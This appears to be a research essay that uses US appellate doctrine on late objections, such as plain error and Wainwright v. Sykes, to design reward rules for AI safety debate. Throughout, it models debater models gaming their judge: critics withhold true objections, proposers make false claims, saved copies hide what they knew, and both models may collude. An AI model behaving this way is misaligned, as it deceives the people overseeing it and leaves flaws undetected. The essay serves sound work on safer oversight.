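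Courts can't measure these losses, but a developer could by running the planted-flaw test described earlier. That test would also show whether the bar had discouraged critics from searching for flaws.

### Why a true objection comes late

New Jersey's appeal courts often infer from a lawyer's silence at trial that the error did no harm. Brown, Griffiths and Scheuerman, three criminal justice researchers, dispute this. A lawyer with good grounds for an objection may worry that it will annoy the jurors or draw their attention to damaging evidence. If the judge upholds the objection, the jurors may suspect that the lawyer is hiding something, and if the judge overrules it, the lawyer loses credibility. Lawyers often have to weigh these risks in an instant.

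In a preliminary analysis of New Jersey appeals about prosecutors' misconduct from 2010 to 2015, the three researchers found that defendants raised an issue for the first time on appeal in about a third of cases. Fewer than 5% of those defendants won relief. Courts may have been rejecting many true objections, or most of the late objections may have been weak. The researchers don't report a success rate for objections made on time, which would have helped show which explanation was right.

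An AI critic could learn to avoid annoying its judge too. Suppose it has a 60% chance of winning if it only complains about a missing test. It also suspects a security flaw but thinks there is only a 40% chance that it is right. If it mentions the flaw and turns out to be right, its chance of winning rises to 90%. If it is wrong, the judge trusts it less and its chance falls to 30%. Mentioning the flaw would give it an overall chance of

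0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.54

so it does better to say nothing, although the company would certainly want to hear about a 40% chance of a security flaw. If the critic becomes sure later on, a deadline may prevent it from speaking. A designer could reduce this problem by letting the critic state how confident it is, and by telling the judge not to hold a cautious objection against it if it proves wrong.

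Other lawyers make mistakes. Roger Coleman lost his chance of federal review because his lawyer was late in filing a notice of appeal, a task the Supreme Court described as "purely ministerial". In King and colleagues' sample of cases without a death sentence, more than 92% of the prisoners had no lawyer.

The equivalent in AI debate is a critic that is weaker than the proposer or has less time to search. If revoked access depends on twelve parts of the program and the critic can examine only six before its first turn, it has an even chance of finding a flaw in one of the twelve by then. Even when the same model plays both roles, the proposer may have spent hours on the change before the critic sees it. A strict deadline would then benefit the debater that had more time to prepare.

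An objection can also become valid only after the trial. Heytens (2006), in *Managing Transitional Moments in Criminal Cases*, studied what happens when the law changes before an appeal is over. In the 1990s, many federal courts required judges rather than juries to decide how much of a drug a defendant had dealt in. In *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), the Supreme Court held that juries must decide facts that raise the maximum sentence. A lawyer who had asked for a jury decision on drug quantity a year earlier would have been asking the trial judge to disobey the law. But appeal courts held that defendants whose lawyers hadn't asked had forfeited the point.

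Heytens argues that penalising this kind of silence achieves very little. The objection couldn't have prevented the error, because the judge had no power to accept it. The lawyer also had no reason to save it for later, since sandbagging is useful only if the trial judge might otherwise fix the problem and leave nothing to appeal. An objection could still have prompted the prosecutor to add evidence to the record, but Heytens considers this too small a benefit to justify the penalty. Lawyers who make futile objections as a precaution also use up time, weaken their better arguments and may irritate the judge.

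In a debate, something the proposer says later can make an objection valid. Suppose the program wipes its stored copy of users' access rights as soon as an administrator revokes someone's access, so the critic rightly doesn't object. In its second turn, the proposer answers a complaint about speed by changing the program to wipe the copy only every ten minutes, which can let a user keep revoked access until the next wipe. If the deadline for objecting to the stored copy has already passed, the critic can't raise this new problem. Counting the deadline from when the critic could first have known of the problem would solve this. That rule works less well if the code was always available but the critic had no reason to read the relevant part until the proposer's second turn, because the critic could have known earlier only by reading all the code.

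Heytens calls sandbagging "frequently invoked but rarely documented". If most late objections in court are honest, forfeiture mainly hurts people who weren't trying to gain an advantage. But few lawyers would admit to sandbagging, and the rule itself may deter it. An AI critic trained to win could also learn to sandbag much more often than lawyers do.

### Who could have prevented the error?

Forfeiture can also benefit the side that makes the error. In a Kansas case, the prosecutor mentioned the results of a lie-detector test despite a judge's order not to, and the defence lawyer didn't object. The appeal court held that the defendant had forfeited the complaint, though it did "not condone such action".

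Darryl Brown argues in *Does It Matter Who Objects?* (2020) that such results follow naturally from the rule. If the defence objects to an improper comment, the prosecutor will probably just have to follow the rules, as they should have done anyway. If the defence says nothing, the prosecutor keeps the advantage, and an appeal court will probably uphold the conviction. The rule that discourages defendants from sandbagging therefore also encourages prosecutors to risk errors.

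Economists call this *moral hazard*. People take less care to prevent a harm when someone else has to pay for it. In Brown's example, a rancher must pay whenever the cattle trample a neighbour's crops, so the neighbour has little reason to build a fence and may even plant tastier crops near the boundary.

Brown compares legal errors to accidents that either of two people could have prevented. If the law makes one of them responsible, the other can take less care. Brown therefore argues that the duty should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most easily, a principle that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed for accident law. In a trial, this is usually the party about to make the error. That party knows its own evidence and plans, and it can avoid the error by doing nothing, while an objection requires time for argument and a ruling. If a witness unexpectedly repeats hearsay, the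 two sides may be equally able to prevent the error.

Brown proposes to reverse the penalty. If the winning side caused an error, the loser could appeal without having objected and get the same review as someone who had. The winner would keep the judgment if the error was harmless. Brown points out that the *Brady* rule on evidence favourable to the defendant already works similarly. The defendant can't object to something nobody has revealed, so the prosecutor bears the risk of losing the conviction.

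Brown expects that defendants would rarely save their objections for appeal, because an acquittal is final, while a successful appeal usually brings only another trial, and the defendant may be in prison until then. An error serious enough to overturn a verdict is also normally worth stopping when it happens. Brown admits some exceptions, such as racial bias in choosing the grand jury that approves the charges. If the defendant objected before trial, a new grand jury would probably approve the same charges, whereas a successful appeal on this ground automatically overturns the conviction.

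This part of the argument doesn't carry over well to AI debate, because a critic doesn't go to prison while it waits for a new hearing. If training rewards a win in the second hearing as much as a win in the first, a critic can benefit from reserving even a strong objection, as the one that held back the ten-minute gap did. A developer who adopted Brown's rule unchanged would bring back the incentive to reserve objections.

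### A party that cannot see its own mistake

Epps (2020), in *Perfecting Issue Preservation*, agrees that courts have ignored the incentives of the side that makes the error, but doubts that reversing the penalty would prevent many errors. Prosecutors often don't realise they are making one. Lawyers tend to find their own side's arguments the most convincing, which psychologists call *motivated reasoning*. The opponent may know less about the evidence but is much more likely to notice its flaws.

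Epps also thinks Brown leaves out a third possible outcome for the prosecutor, in which the defence objects and the judge wrongly allows the evidence. The defendant would then have a preserved objection that could get the conviction overturned. Prosecutors take this risk anyway, so they may not be motivated by the hope that the defence will stay silent.

Brown's rule would probably lead to more new trials, which are hard on witnesses and may be less accurate because evidence has disappeared. Epps doubts that every breach of the rules justifies a new trial. In *Crawford v. Washington*, prosecutors used a statement by the defendant's wife that cast doubt on his claim of self-defence. He had used a state rule to keep her from testifying, and the Supreme Court held that the Constitution barred her statement. Epps asks whether the conviction would have been unfair or inaccurate if the defence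 lawyer had never thought of this objection. If not, a court has little reason to hold another trial. Epps thinks the plain error doctrine already deals with the forfeited errors that matter.

Another difficulty is that prosecutors can't appeal an acquittal. A defence lawyer who wins with a bad legal argument keeps the win, so prosecutors already have to watch for both sides' errors. Brown's rule would shift more of that work from defence lawyers to prosecutors. Epps prefers a smaller change that would make it easier to appeal over a forfeited error if the error was obvious at the time and the prosecutor largely caused it.

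Neither Brown nor Epps has data on how often prosecutors break a rule because they expect nobody to object, or how many new trials a reversed penalty would cause. Brown is convincing about the direction of the incentive, but Epps gives good reasons to think its effect in court may be small. The effect could be much larger in AI debate, because a proposer can learn over many thousands of training debates which errors the critic misses.

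### A proposer that faces one objection

Suppose a proposer wins 60% of the time with an honest argument. If it falsely claims that the program wipes the stored copy as soon as someone loses access, it wins 80% of the time unless the critic exposes the claim. Let *d* be the probability that the critic does so. If the judge then simply ignores the false claim, the proposer is back to a 60% chance, and its overall chance is

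0.80(1 − *d*) + 0.60*d* = 0.80 − 0.20*d*

This is more than 60% unless the critic always exposes the claim, so the proposer is in the same position as Brown's prosecutor. Letting the proposer amend the software after an objection can create the same incentive, because a proposer that can fix flaws later has less reason to look for them beforehand. The designer could reward the proposer slightly less for winning after such a correction than for winning after it disclosed the flaw on its own.

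If a false claim costs the proposer the whole debate, as a wrong step does in doubly-efficient debate, lying pays only when *d* is below 25%. But a critic with a single chance to object may well miss more than three quarters of the false claims. If it exposes 20% of them, the proposer wins 64% of the time by lying. Suppose the developer also checks finished debates and cancels the win whenever it finds such a claim. If this check catches 20% of the false claims that the critic missed, the proposer's chance falls to

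0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 0.51

and honesty pays again. The check puts part of the duty on the proposer, as Brown recommends, without rewarding the critic for waiting.

Without such a check, the critic's silence can become less reassuring as training continues. Suppose half of the flaws in the proposer's early work are obvious, and the critic catches 90% of those but only 20% of the subtle ones, or 55% overall. If the proposer learns to avoid only the obvious flaws, the critic's success rate falls to 20%, even though the critic is no worse. The developer would see fewer objections and could easily conclude that the software had become safe. Training the critic at the same time may help, but only if it learns to find subtle flaws as fast as the proposer learns to produce them.

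The motivated reasoning Epps describes limits what any penalty on the proposer can achieve, because a proposer that sincerely believes its change is safe can't disclose a flaw it hasn't noticed. The easiest way to prevent an error therefore depends on the error. Only the proposer knows about its failed trial with the dismissed employee's account, so it should have to disclose the trial. Either debater could work out the ten-minute gap from the code, but the critic has more reason to look for it, so the critic should keep the duty to raise such flaws. The proposer should still lose reward if its private reasoning shows that it knew about them.

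The cost of a new trial is a weaker objection in AI debate, at least until the company adopts the change. After that, a new debate may come too late, because a dismissed employee could already have copied the files.

Epps's distinction between errors that affect the outcome and errors that don't is worth keeping. If the proposer says the change makes the program five times faster and the true figure is four, the judge would probably have approved it anyway. If the developer cancelled wins because of such small errors, the proposer would learn to be vague, which would make shifting positions harder to catch. The developer can test whether an error mattered by correcting the false statement in a copy of the transcript and asking the judge to decide again several times. An appeal court, by contrast, usually has to estimate what a jury would have done.

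The checks should also cover critics. A critic that wins with a false objection may never be corrected, like a defence lawyer who wins an acquittal with a bad argument. The company doesn't adopt the change, so nobody learns from using it that it was safe. A developer that investigates only approved changes will catch the proposer's false claims but miss the critic's false objections.

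## How can a late but true objection be let in without rewarding delay?

Deadlines in court have exceptions. An appeal court can correct an error that is obvious and serious enough even though nobody objected in time, and some courts excuse a party that had a good reason for its silence. A court can also raise a point that neither side mentioned, or order an extra brief so that the other side can answer a late argument. An AI debate could use all of these measures, but they are harder for the judge to apply than a deadline, and a critic trained to win would look for ways to exploit them.

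### Errors too obvious to ignore

When a party failed to object in time, a federal appeal court asks whether the mistake was a *plain error*. Speir and Mohebbi describe the test, which has four parts:

1. There must be an error. If the trial judge did nothing wrong, the late objection fails, just as a timely one would have.
2. The error must be clear or obvious under current law. This usually means that a higher court has already decided the point. If appeal courts in different regions disagree about it, the error is almost never plain.
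3. There must be a reasonable probability that the result would have been different without the error.
4. The error must seriously affect the "fairness, integrity or public reputation" of the proceedings.

Even then, the court may correct the error but doesn't have to. O'Connor wrote in Olano's case that a court should certainly do so if the error led to an innocent person's conviction, but she did not limit the test to such cases.

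An error can become plain after the trial. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Henderson v. United States* (2013), a judge had given Armarcion Henderson a longer prison sentence so that he could enter a drug treatment programme. When the judge asked if there was any reason not to impose the sentence, Henderson's lawyer answered "Procedurally, no." Courts disagreed at the time about whether such sentences were lawful. Before Henderson's appeal was decided, the Supreme Court ruled in another case that they were not. In *Henderson*, it held that the error was plain because it was obvious by the time of the appeal. Justice Breyer wrote that plain-error review is "not a grading system for trial judges". The same approach suits AI debate, because the company needs to know whether the objection is now clearly right, which is a separate question from whether anyone should have seen it earlier.

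The government argued that this ruling would give lawyers less reason to object at trial. Breyer replied that a lawyer who would keep quiet for a slightly better chance of arguing plain error later was imaginary. Such a lawyer would have to hope that the law changed in the client's favour between the trial and the appeal, and that the error met the rest of the plain-error test. This reassurance doesn't carry over to AI debate, because a critic that has already found the ten-minute gap doesn't need anything to change and can probably predict that the gap will look obvious once someone points it out.

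Cunningham (2010), in *Appellate Review of Unpreserved Questions in Criminal Cases*, objects that the test defeats one purpose of a deadline. To show that the error affected the outcome, a defendant more or less has to show that the appeal would succeed, so the court examines the merits of the objection to decide whether it came too late to be considered. New York's intermediate appeal courts may hear a late objection "in the interest of justice". Cunningham finds that they seem to do so when the defendant has a winning argument, and otherwise call the objection too late.

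The wasted effort matters less in AI debate, because running an AI judge for longer costs little. The more serious problem raised by the criticism is that only a judge who can already tell which late objections are right can apply the test, and such a judge hardly needs protection from the wrong ones. A debate therefore needs a definition of "plain" that a weak judge can apply. For example, the critic could supply a check that a program runs on a copy of the company's software. The program revokes a user's access at noon and tries to open a file as that user at 12:05. If the file opens, the judge can accept the objection without understanding the cause.

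Suppose this exception lets in the 40% of true objections for which critics can supply a successful test, along with the 1% of false ones for which a misleading test gets through. It would still keep out true objections about flaws that no quick test reveals, such as a confusing design that will lead programmers to make mistakes next year.

### A good reason for being late

Federal courts that review state convictions once heard most late claims unless the prisoner had deliberately bypassed the state courts. The U.S. Supreme Court replaced this lenient test, which had helped Noia, in *Wainwright v. Sykes* (1977). A Florida jury had convicted Sykes of murder after police officers testified that he admitted shooting a man. Sykes had been drinking that day and later claimed that he hadn't understood the officers' warnings about his rights, but his lawyer never raised this at the trial.

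The Court held that a prisoner in this position must show *cause*, meaning a good reason for the delay, and *prejudice*, meaning actual harm from the error. Sykes gave no reason for his delay. The other evidence against him was also strong, since he had told his wife to call the police, saying he had just shot Gilbert.

The U.S. Supreme Court left the meaning of "cause" to later cases. In *Murray v. Carrier* (1986), a defence lawyer had asked to see what the victim told the police, and the trial judge had refused. The lawyer listed the refusal as an error in the notice of appeal but left it out of the petition that followed, probably by mistake. A lower court wanted to find out whether the omission was an oversight or a tactic, and would have excused an oversight. The Supreme Court rejected this approach and held that a prisoner must normally point to "some objective factor external to the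 defense" that got in the lawyer's way. A competent lawyer's mistake doesn't count.

The Court reasoned that a late claim causes the same disruption whether or not the lawyer meant to delay it. Hearings about lawyers' motives would also be expensive and could discourage lawyers from taking such cases.

A claim can also be too new for anyone to have made it in time. Ross, the prisoner in *Reed v. Ross* (1984), was tried for murder in North Carolina, which had required defendants to prove self-defence for over a century. His lawyer didn't challenge this requirement in his 1969 appeal, and the U.S. Supreme Court held such requirements unconstitutional only in 1975. The Court excused the delay because the lawyer had no reasonable basis for the argument in 1969, and so couldn't have been holding it back as a tactic. Prisoners who had missed the same argument in 1975 were not excused, because dozens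 of other defendants had made it by then.

Similarly, a party that asks a civil court to reopen a judgment because of new evidence must show that it couldn't have found the evidence in time even with reasonable diligence.

In the software debate, a critic would have an outside reason for delay if the proposer changed the program in its second turn, if the critic couldn't read the relevant code until then, or if the proposer hid its failed trial. A script can check all three against the debate's records, so no one has to determine the critic's intent.

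But a critic that overlooked the gap would have no excuse under *Murray v. Carrier*. Justice Brennan, dissenting from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in Sykes's case, thought such oversights were the usual reason for late claims. He argued that no rational lawyer would hold a claim back, because a lawyer who objects in time and loses can still raise the point in a later court. In a debate, objecting early gives the proposer more chances to answer, so Brennan's argument is less reassuring about AI critics than about lawyers.

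In *Engle v. Isaac* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court predicted that victims of a fundamental miscarriage of justice could always show cause and prejudice. Four years later, in Carrier's case, the Court made an exception for those who couldn't. A federal court may hear a late claim, whatever the reason for the delay, if a constitutional violation has probably led to the conviction of someone who is actually innocent. Carrier could still qualify if the victim's statements showed his innocence.

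In a debate, the closest equivalent to a prisoner's convincing evidence of innocence is an objection that shows the answer is wrong, not just badly argued. Courts can keep their exception narrow because few prisoners have such evidence. But almost every serious objection to a software change amounts to a claim that the change is unsafe, so critics could avoid any deadline if the judge accepted such claims without proof. The judge should therefore require the same kind of proof for these claims as for a plain error, such as a test that the program fails.

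### An answer from the other side

Courts can also let the opponent answer a late argument. *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020) lists recent cases in which the U.S. Supreme Court had asked for extra briefs. In one, *Babb v. Wilkie*, a lawyer raised a point about alternative remedies for the first time at oral argument, and the Court ordered both sides to write about it. According to Speir and Mohebbi, the Tenth Circuit considers whether a new argument would unfairly surprise the other side and whether the record contains the facts needed to decide it. An extra brief gives the other side time to respond, but it may not supply missing facts. Missing facts are a less serious problem in AI debate, because the debaters can usually run another test.

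A debate could give the proposer one more turn whenever the critic's last turn contains a new objection. With the win rates used earlier, this cuts the critic's chance of winning with a late objection from 80% to 55%, which is below the 60% chance it would have if it raised the objection early.

The proposer would then have the last word and could misuse it too. The designer should limit the extra turn to answering the new objection and tell the judge to ignore any new evidence in it that a program can't check.

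This rule still needs a classifier to recognise new objections, but the classifier's mistakes matter much less than they would if new objections were barred. If it wrongly flags a proper response as a new objection, the proposer only gets an unnecessary turn.

### When the judge raises the point

A court can sometimes raise an issue that both sides missed. Steinman (2012), in *Appellate Courts as First Responders*, writes that appeals courts decide questions no lower court has ruled on surprisingly often. The Supreme Court set a limit on courts raising issues themselves in Evelyn Sineneng-Smith's case. She ran an immigration consulting firm and collected more than $3.3 million for applications she knew were too late to get her clients legal residence. A jury convicted her under a law against encouraging people to stay in the country illegally.

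On appeal, she argued that the law didn't cover her conduct and that the Constitution protected that conduct. The Ninth Circuit judges instead invited three outside organisations to argue that the law was too broad because it might punish other people's protected speech. They gave these groups 20 minutes and her lawyer 10, and then struck the law down on that ground.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously sent the case back. Justice Ginsburg wrote that courts should normally decide the questions the parties present, a principle she called "supple, not ironclad". A judge may take "a modest initiating role", such as correcting an obvious miscount of the days before a deadline. In criminal cases, courts have departed from the principle mostly to protect people without lawyers. That exception may be a useful precedent for debates in which the critic is much weaker than the proposer.

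If an AI judge noticed the phrase "ten minutes" and asked what happens when an administrator revokes someone's access, neither debater would gain from having kept quiet. But a weak judge will often not think of the question. It may also decide the debate on a mistaken theory of its own without hearing from either side. The designer could let the judge ask one question about something already in the transcript, and require it to read both debaters' answers before deciding.

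A critic could try to exploit this by hinting at "stale data" so that the judge asks about revoked access. The critic would then have raised the gap late without appearing to. If the judge's question follows such a hint, the developer should treat the resulting objection as if the critic had raised it.

### A thousand late objections

A made-up example shows how much it could help to let the proposer reply. Suppose critics raise 1,000 new objections in the last turns of their debates. Of these, 300 are true and the critics found them late. The other 700 are false, and the critics held them back so that the proposer couldn't reply. If the judge doesn't accept an objection, the proposer's answer stands.

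When the proposer doesn't answer, the judge accepts 90% of the true objections and 60% of the false ones. When the proposer answers, the judge accepts only 15% of the false objections but also fewer of the true ones, 85%, because the proposer sometimes talks the judge out of a good objection.

| Policy | True objections that fail | False objections that succeed | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
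| Hear them without an answer | 30 | 420 | 450 |
| Bar them | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Hear them with an answer | 45 | 105 | 150 |

Adopting a dangerous change is usually worse than rejecting a good one, so the totals can mislead. If a missed flaw is twice as bad as a lost improvement, barring late objections becomes the worst policy, with a weighted total of 600. Hearing them unanswered gives 480, and hearing them with an answer gives 195. Hearing them with an answer remains the best policy until a missed flaw is 21 times as bad as a lost improvement. Beyond that, the 15 extra true objections that succeed without an answer outweigh the extra false ones.

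These figures depend heavily on how well the proposer's answers expose false objections. If 40% of false objections, instead of 15%, survived an answer, there would be 325 wrong verdicts, slightly more than the bar produces. A developer should measure this rate before choosing a policy.

The count also treats the number of objections as fixed, although a bar gives critics a reason to stop holding them back. The bar can't have this effect on objections that a critic really did find late. Suppose critics keep searching as hard as before, so that they still find 300 true objections in the last turn:

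| Withholding that the bar deters | False objections left | Share of excluded objections that are true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 30% |
| Half | 350 | 46% |
| 90% | 70 | 81% |
| 99% | 7 | 98% |

A designer can't judge a bar on late objections only by the objections that still arrive under it, because those make the bar look worse the better it works. Once the bar has deterred 90% of the withholding, 370 late objections remain. The judge would make 300 mistakes by excluding them and only 72 by hearing them unanswered. But if critics learned that the judge would hear them, they would start holding back false objections again, and mistakes would return to 450.

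An answer avoids much of this problem because it reduces the advantage of withholding an objection. If an answer also deterred 90% of withholding, the judge would make about 56 mistakes.

### Did the critic already know?

A critic may have held back a true objection or raised a false one by honest mistake. To treat critics fairly, a developer would need to know when each one first noticed the point. Courts usually infer this from what a diligent person would have found. In *McCleskey v. Zant* (1991), a prisoner's second federal petition challenged how the authorities had used another inmate to get information from him. He had left this claim out of his first petition, and new evidence had appeared since. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to excuse the delay because he had taken part in the conversations with the inmate and so already had reason to pursue the claim.

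In Ross's case, the Court looked at whether other lawyers had made the same argument. A developer can run a similar check much more systematically. It could give 100 fresh copies of the critic the code, the proposer's opening and the same amount of time, and ask them to list flaws instead of debating.

If 80 out of 100 critics notice the ten-minute gap early, a critic that raises it only in its last turn looks suspicious but may still be honest. Suppose a quarter of the critics that notice the gap early hold it back, and half of those that miss it find it later. Then 20 critics would raise the gap late on purpose and ten would do so honestly. If only four in 100 noticed the gap early, one would hold it back and 48 would find it later, so a late objection would almost certainly be honest.

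The developer could also save a copy of the critic after its first turn and later ask that copy which flaws it had noticed. Barnes and colleagues used the same method to expose unclear claims, by letting debaters question saved copies of their opponents.

If the developer asks, "Did you know that a user can open files for ten minutes after losing access?", the copy may work out the flaw while answering and then say yes. An open question such as "What flaws have you noticed?" reveals less. The developer should also ask a copy saved before the critic studied the code, to see how often the question alone leads it to the flaw.

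If the earlier copy mentions the gap in five of 50 answers and the later copy mentions it in 40, the critic had probably noticed the gap by the end of its first turn. If the later copy also mentions it in about five, the critic probably hadn't noticed it by then.

A saved copy may also withhold objections, since it has had the same training as the critic in the debate. If the later copy never mentions the gap in 50 answers, that is suspicious too, because a copy that mentioned it at the earlier rate of 10% would have only a 0.5% chance of omitting it every time. A more capable critic could mention the gap just often enough to avoid suspicion. This becomes likelier if the developer uses the answers to set rewards, because training then favours copies that withhold objections. The developer could instead keep the answers out of training and use them only to estimate how common withholding is.

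Researchers are also developing tools that read a model's internal activity, for instance by translating it into text. As of December 2026, these tools are not reliable enough to decide whether a critic deserves a penalty. It is also unclear what they should look for, because a critic may have registered that the program keeps its copy for ten minutes and that administrators can revoke access, but not connected the two facts.

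As with the classifier for new arguments, a larger share of even a fairly good tool's accusations would be wrong as withholding became rarer. If a tool were right about 90% of the 1,000 objections above, about 5% of its accusations would be wrong at first, and almost a third would be wrong once a rule had deterred 90% of the withholding.

### Keeping the objection but cutting the reward

In his dissent in Sykes's case, Brennan called it "senseless" and "misdirected" to punish a lawyer's accidental mistake by refusing to hear the client. The threat of punishment can't prevent many accidents, and the client didn't make the mistake. A bar on late objections misdirects the penalty in the same way, because the critic loses only a debate while the company adopts the flawed change.

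A developer can have the judge consider a late objection in the verdict but give the critic a smaller reward for winning with it. Suppose the critic wins 60% of the time by objecting early and 80% by waiting, because the proposer then has no chance to answer. If an early win earns 1 point and a late win earns 30% less, waiting earns an average of 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 points, compared with 0.60 for objecting early.

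Most honest critics would still speak up. A critic that wins 40% of the time with only minor complaints gains by mentioning a flaw it finds late, because its average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.56. But a critic that is already ahead may do better by saying nothing. If it has a 70% chance of winning and the new flaw would raise this to 90%, mentioning the flaw reduces its average reward from 0.70 to 0.63. The company might then never learn of the flaw.

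One solution is to reduce only what the critic gains from the late objection. Before the last turn, the judge states the probability that the critic will win. If the critic then raises a late objection, it receives that probability plus 40% of the difference between it and the final result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. On average, the critic that was ahead now earns

0.70 + 0.40 × (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.78

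so it does better to mention the flaw. The critic that deliberately held back the gap earns

0.40 + 0.40 × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.56

which is still less than the 0.60 it would have earned by speaking early. If the proposer can answer, holding back earns only 0.46. This scheme works only if the judge's first estimate is reasonably accurate, which a developer can check over many debates.

The reward a critic loses for objecting late should not go to the proposer, because the proposer would then profit when its flaw was found late. But if nobody receives it, the game is no longer zero-sum, as the mathematical arguments for debate mostly assume. Two models trained together might find ways to exploit this, for instance if both earned more on average when late objections were rare. The developer would have to test for such effects.

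Once training is over and the developer uses debates only to reach verdicts, it can hear every late objection, as long as the proposer gets to answer. The critic no longer earns rewards, so hearing a late objection can't teach it to wait. If the developer later trains the critic on those debates, the reduced reward for late objections should apply again.

### The access-rights change under a full set of rules

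Suppose that the company adopts these rules for its four-turn debates:

1. An objection to a step in the proposer's argument is due in the critic's next turn.
2. If the critic's last turn contains a new objection, the proposer gets a fifth turn to answer that objection and nothing else.
3. Either debater may supply a test. A program runs it on a copy of the software and shows everyone the result.
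4. The judge may ask one question about something in the transcript, and both debaters must answer it.
5. A late objection earns the full reward if the records show an outside reason for the delay. Otherwise the critic receives only 40% of the gain.

The proposer describes the stored copy in its first turn. The critic complains only about a missing test, and after the proposer answers, the judge gives the critic a 40% chance of winning. In its last turn, the critic raises the ten-minute gap and supplies the noon test.

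This is a new objection to a step from the first turn, so it is late, but the judge still considers it. If the program wipes the stored copy whenever an administrator revokes access, the file stays closed at 12:05. The proposer uses its fifth turn to point to the relevant line of code, and the judge approves the change. The critic receives 0.24 points, less than the 0.40 it could have expected if it had left the objection out.

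If the program doesn't wipe the copy, the file opens and the judge rejects the change. The records show no outside reason for the delay, so the critic receives 0.64 points instead of the full point it would have received for winning with the same objection in its first turn. The developer doesn't need to decide whether the critic had been hiding the gap or had just noticed it.

A few changes to the story would lead to different results:

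| What happened | What the judge does | Critic's reward if it wins |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer first mentioned the stored copy in its second turn | Hears the objection and the proposer's answer | 1 |
| The proposer hid its failed trial, and the critic found the record just before its last turn | Hears the objection and the proposer's answer | 1 |
| The critic only hinted at "stale data", and the judge asked what happens when someone loses access | Reads both debaters' answers to the question | 0.64 |
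| The critic had no test and said only that old data might be dangerous | Hears the objection and the proposer's answer, but will probably approve the change | 0.64 |

The rules must also cover a critic that stays silent until the judge has approved the change and then asks for a new hearing. In the earlier example of a reserved objection, keeping the gap in reserve gave the critic an 80% chance of winning, of which 30 points came from the second hearing, compared with 70% for raising everything at once. If a win in the second hearing earned only a third of a point, holding the gap back would be worth

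0.50 + 0.30 × ⅓ = 0.60

which is less than 0.70. A critic that honestly found the gap after the verdict would still have a reason to report it.

The company should grant the new hearing if the noon test opens the file, even if the critic clearly knew about the gap all along. It should also switch the change off during the hearing, because a dismissed employee needs much less than ten minutes to copy a customer list.
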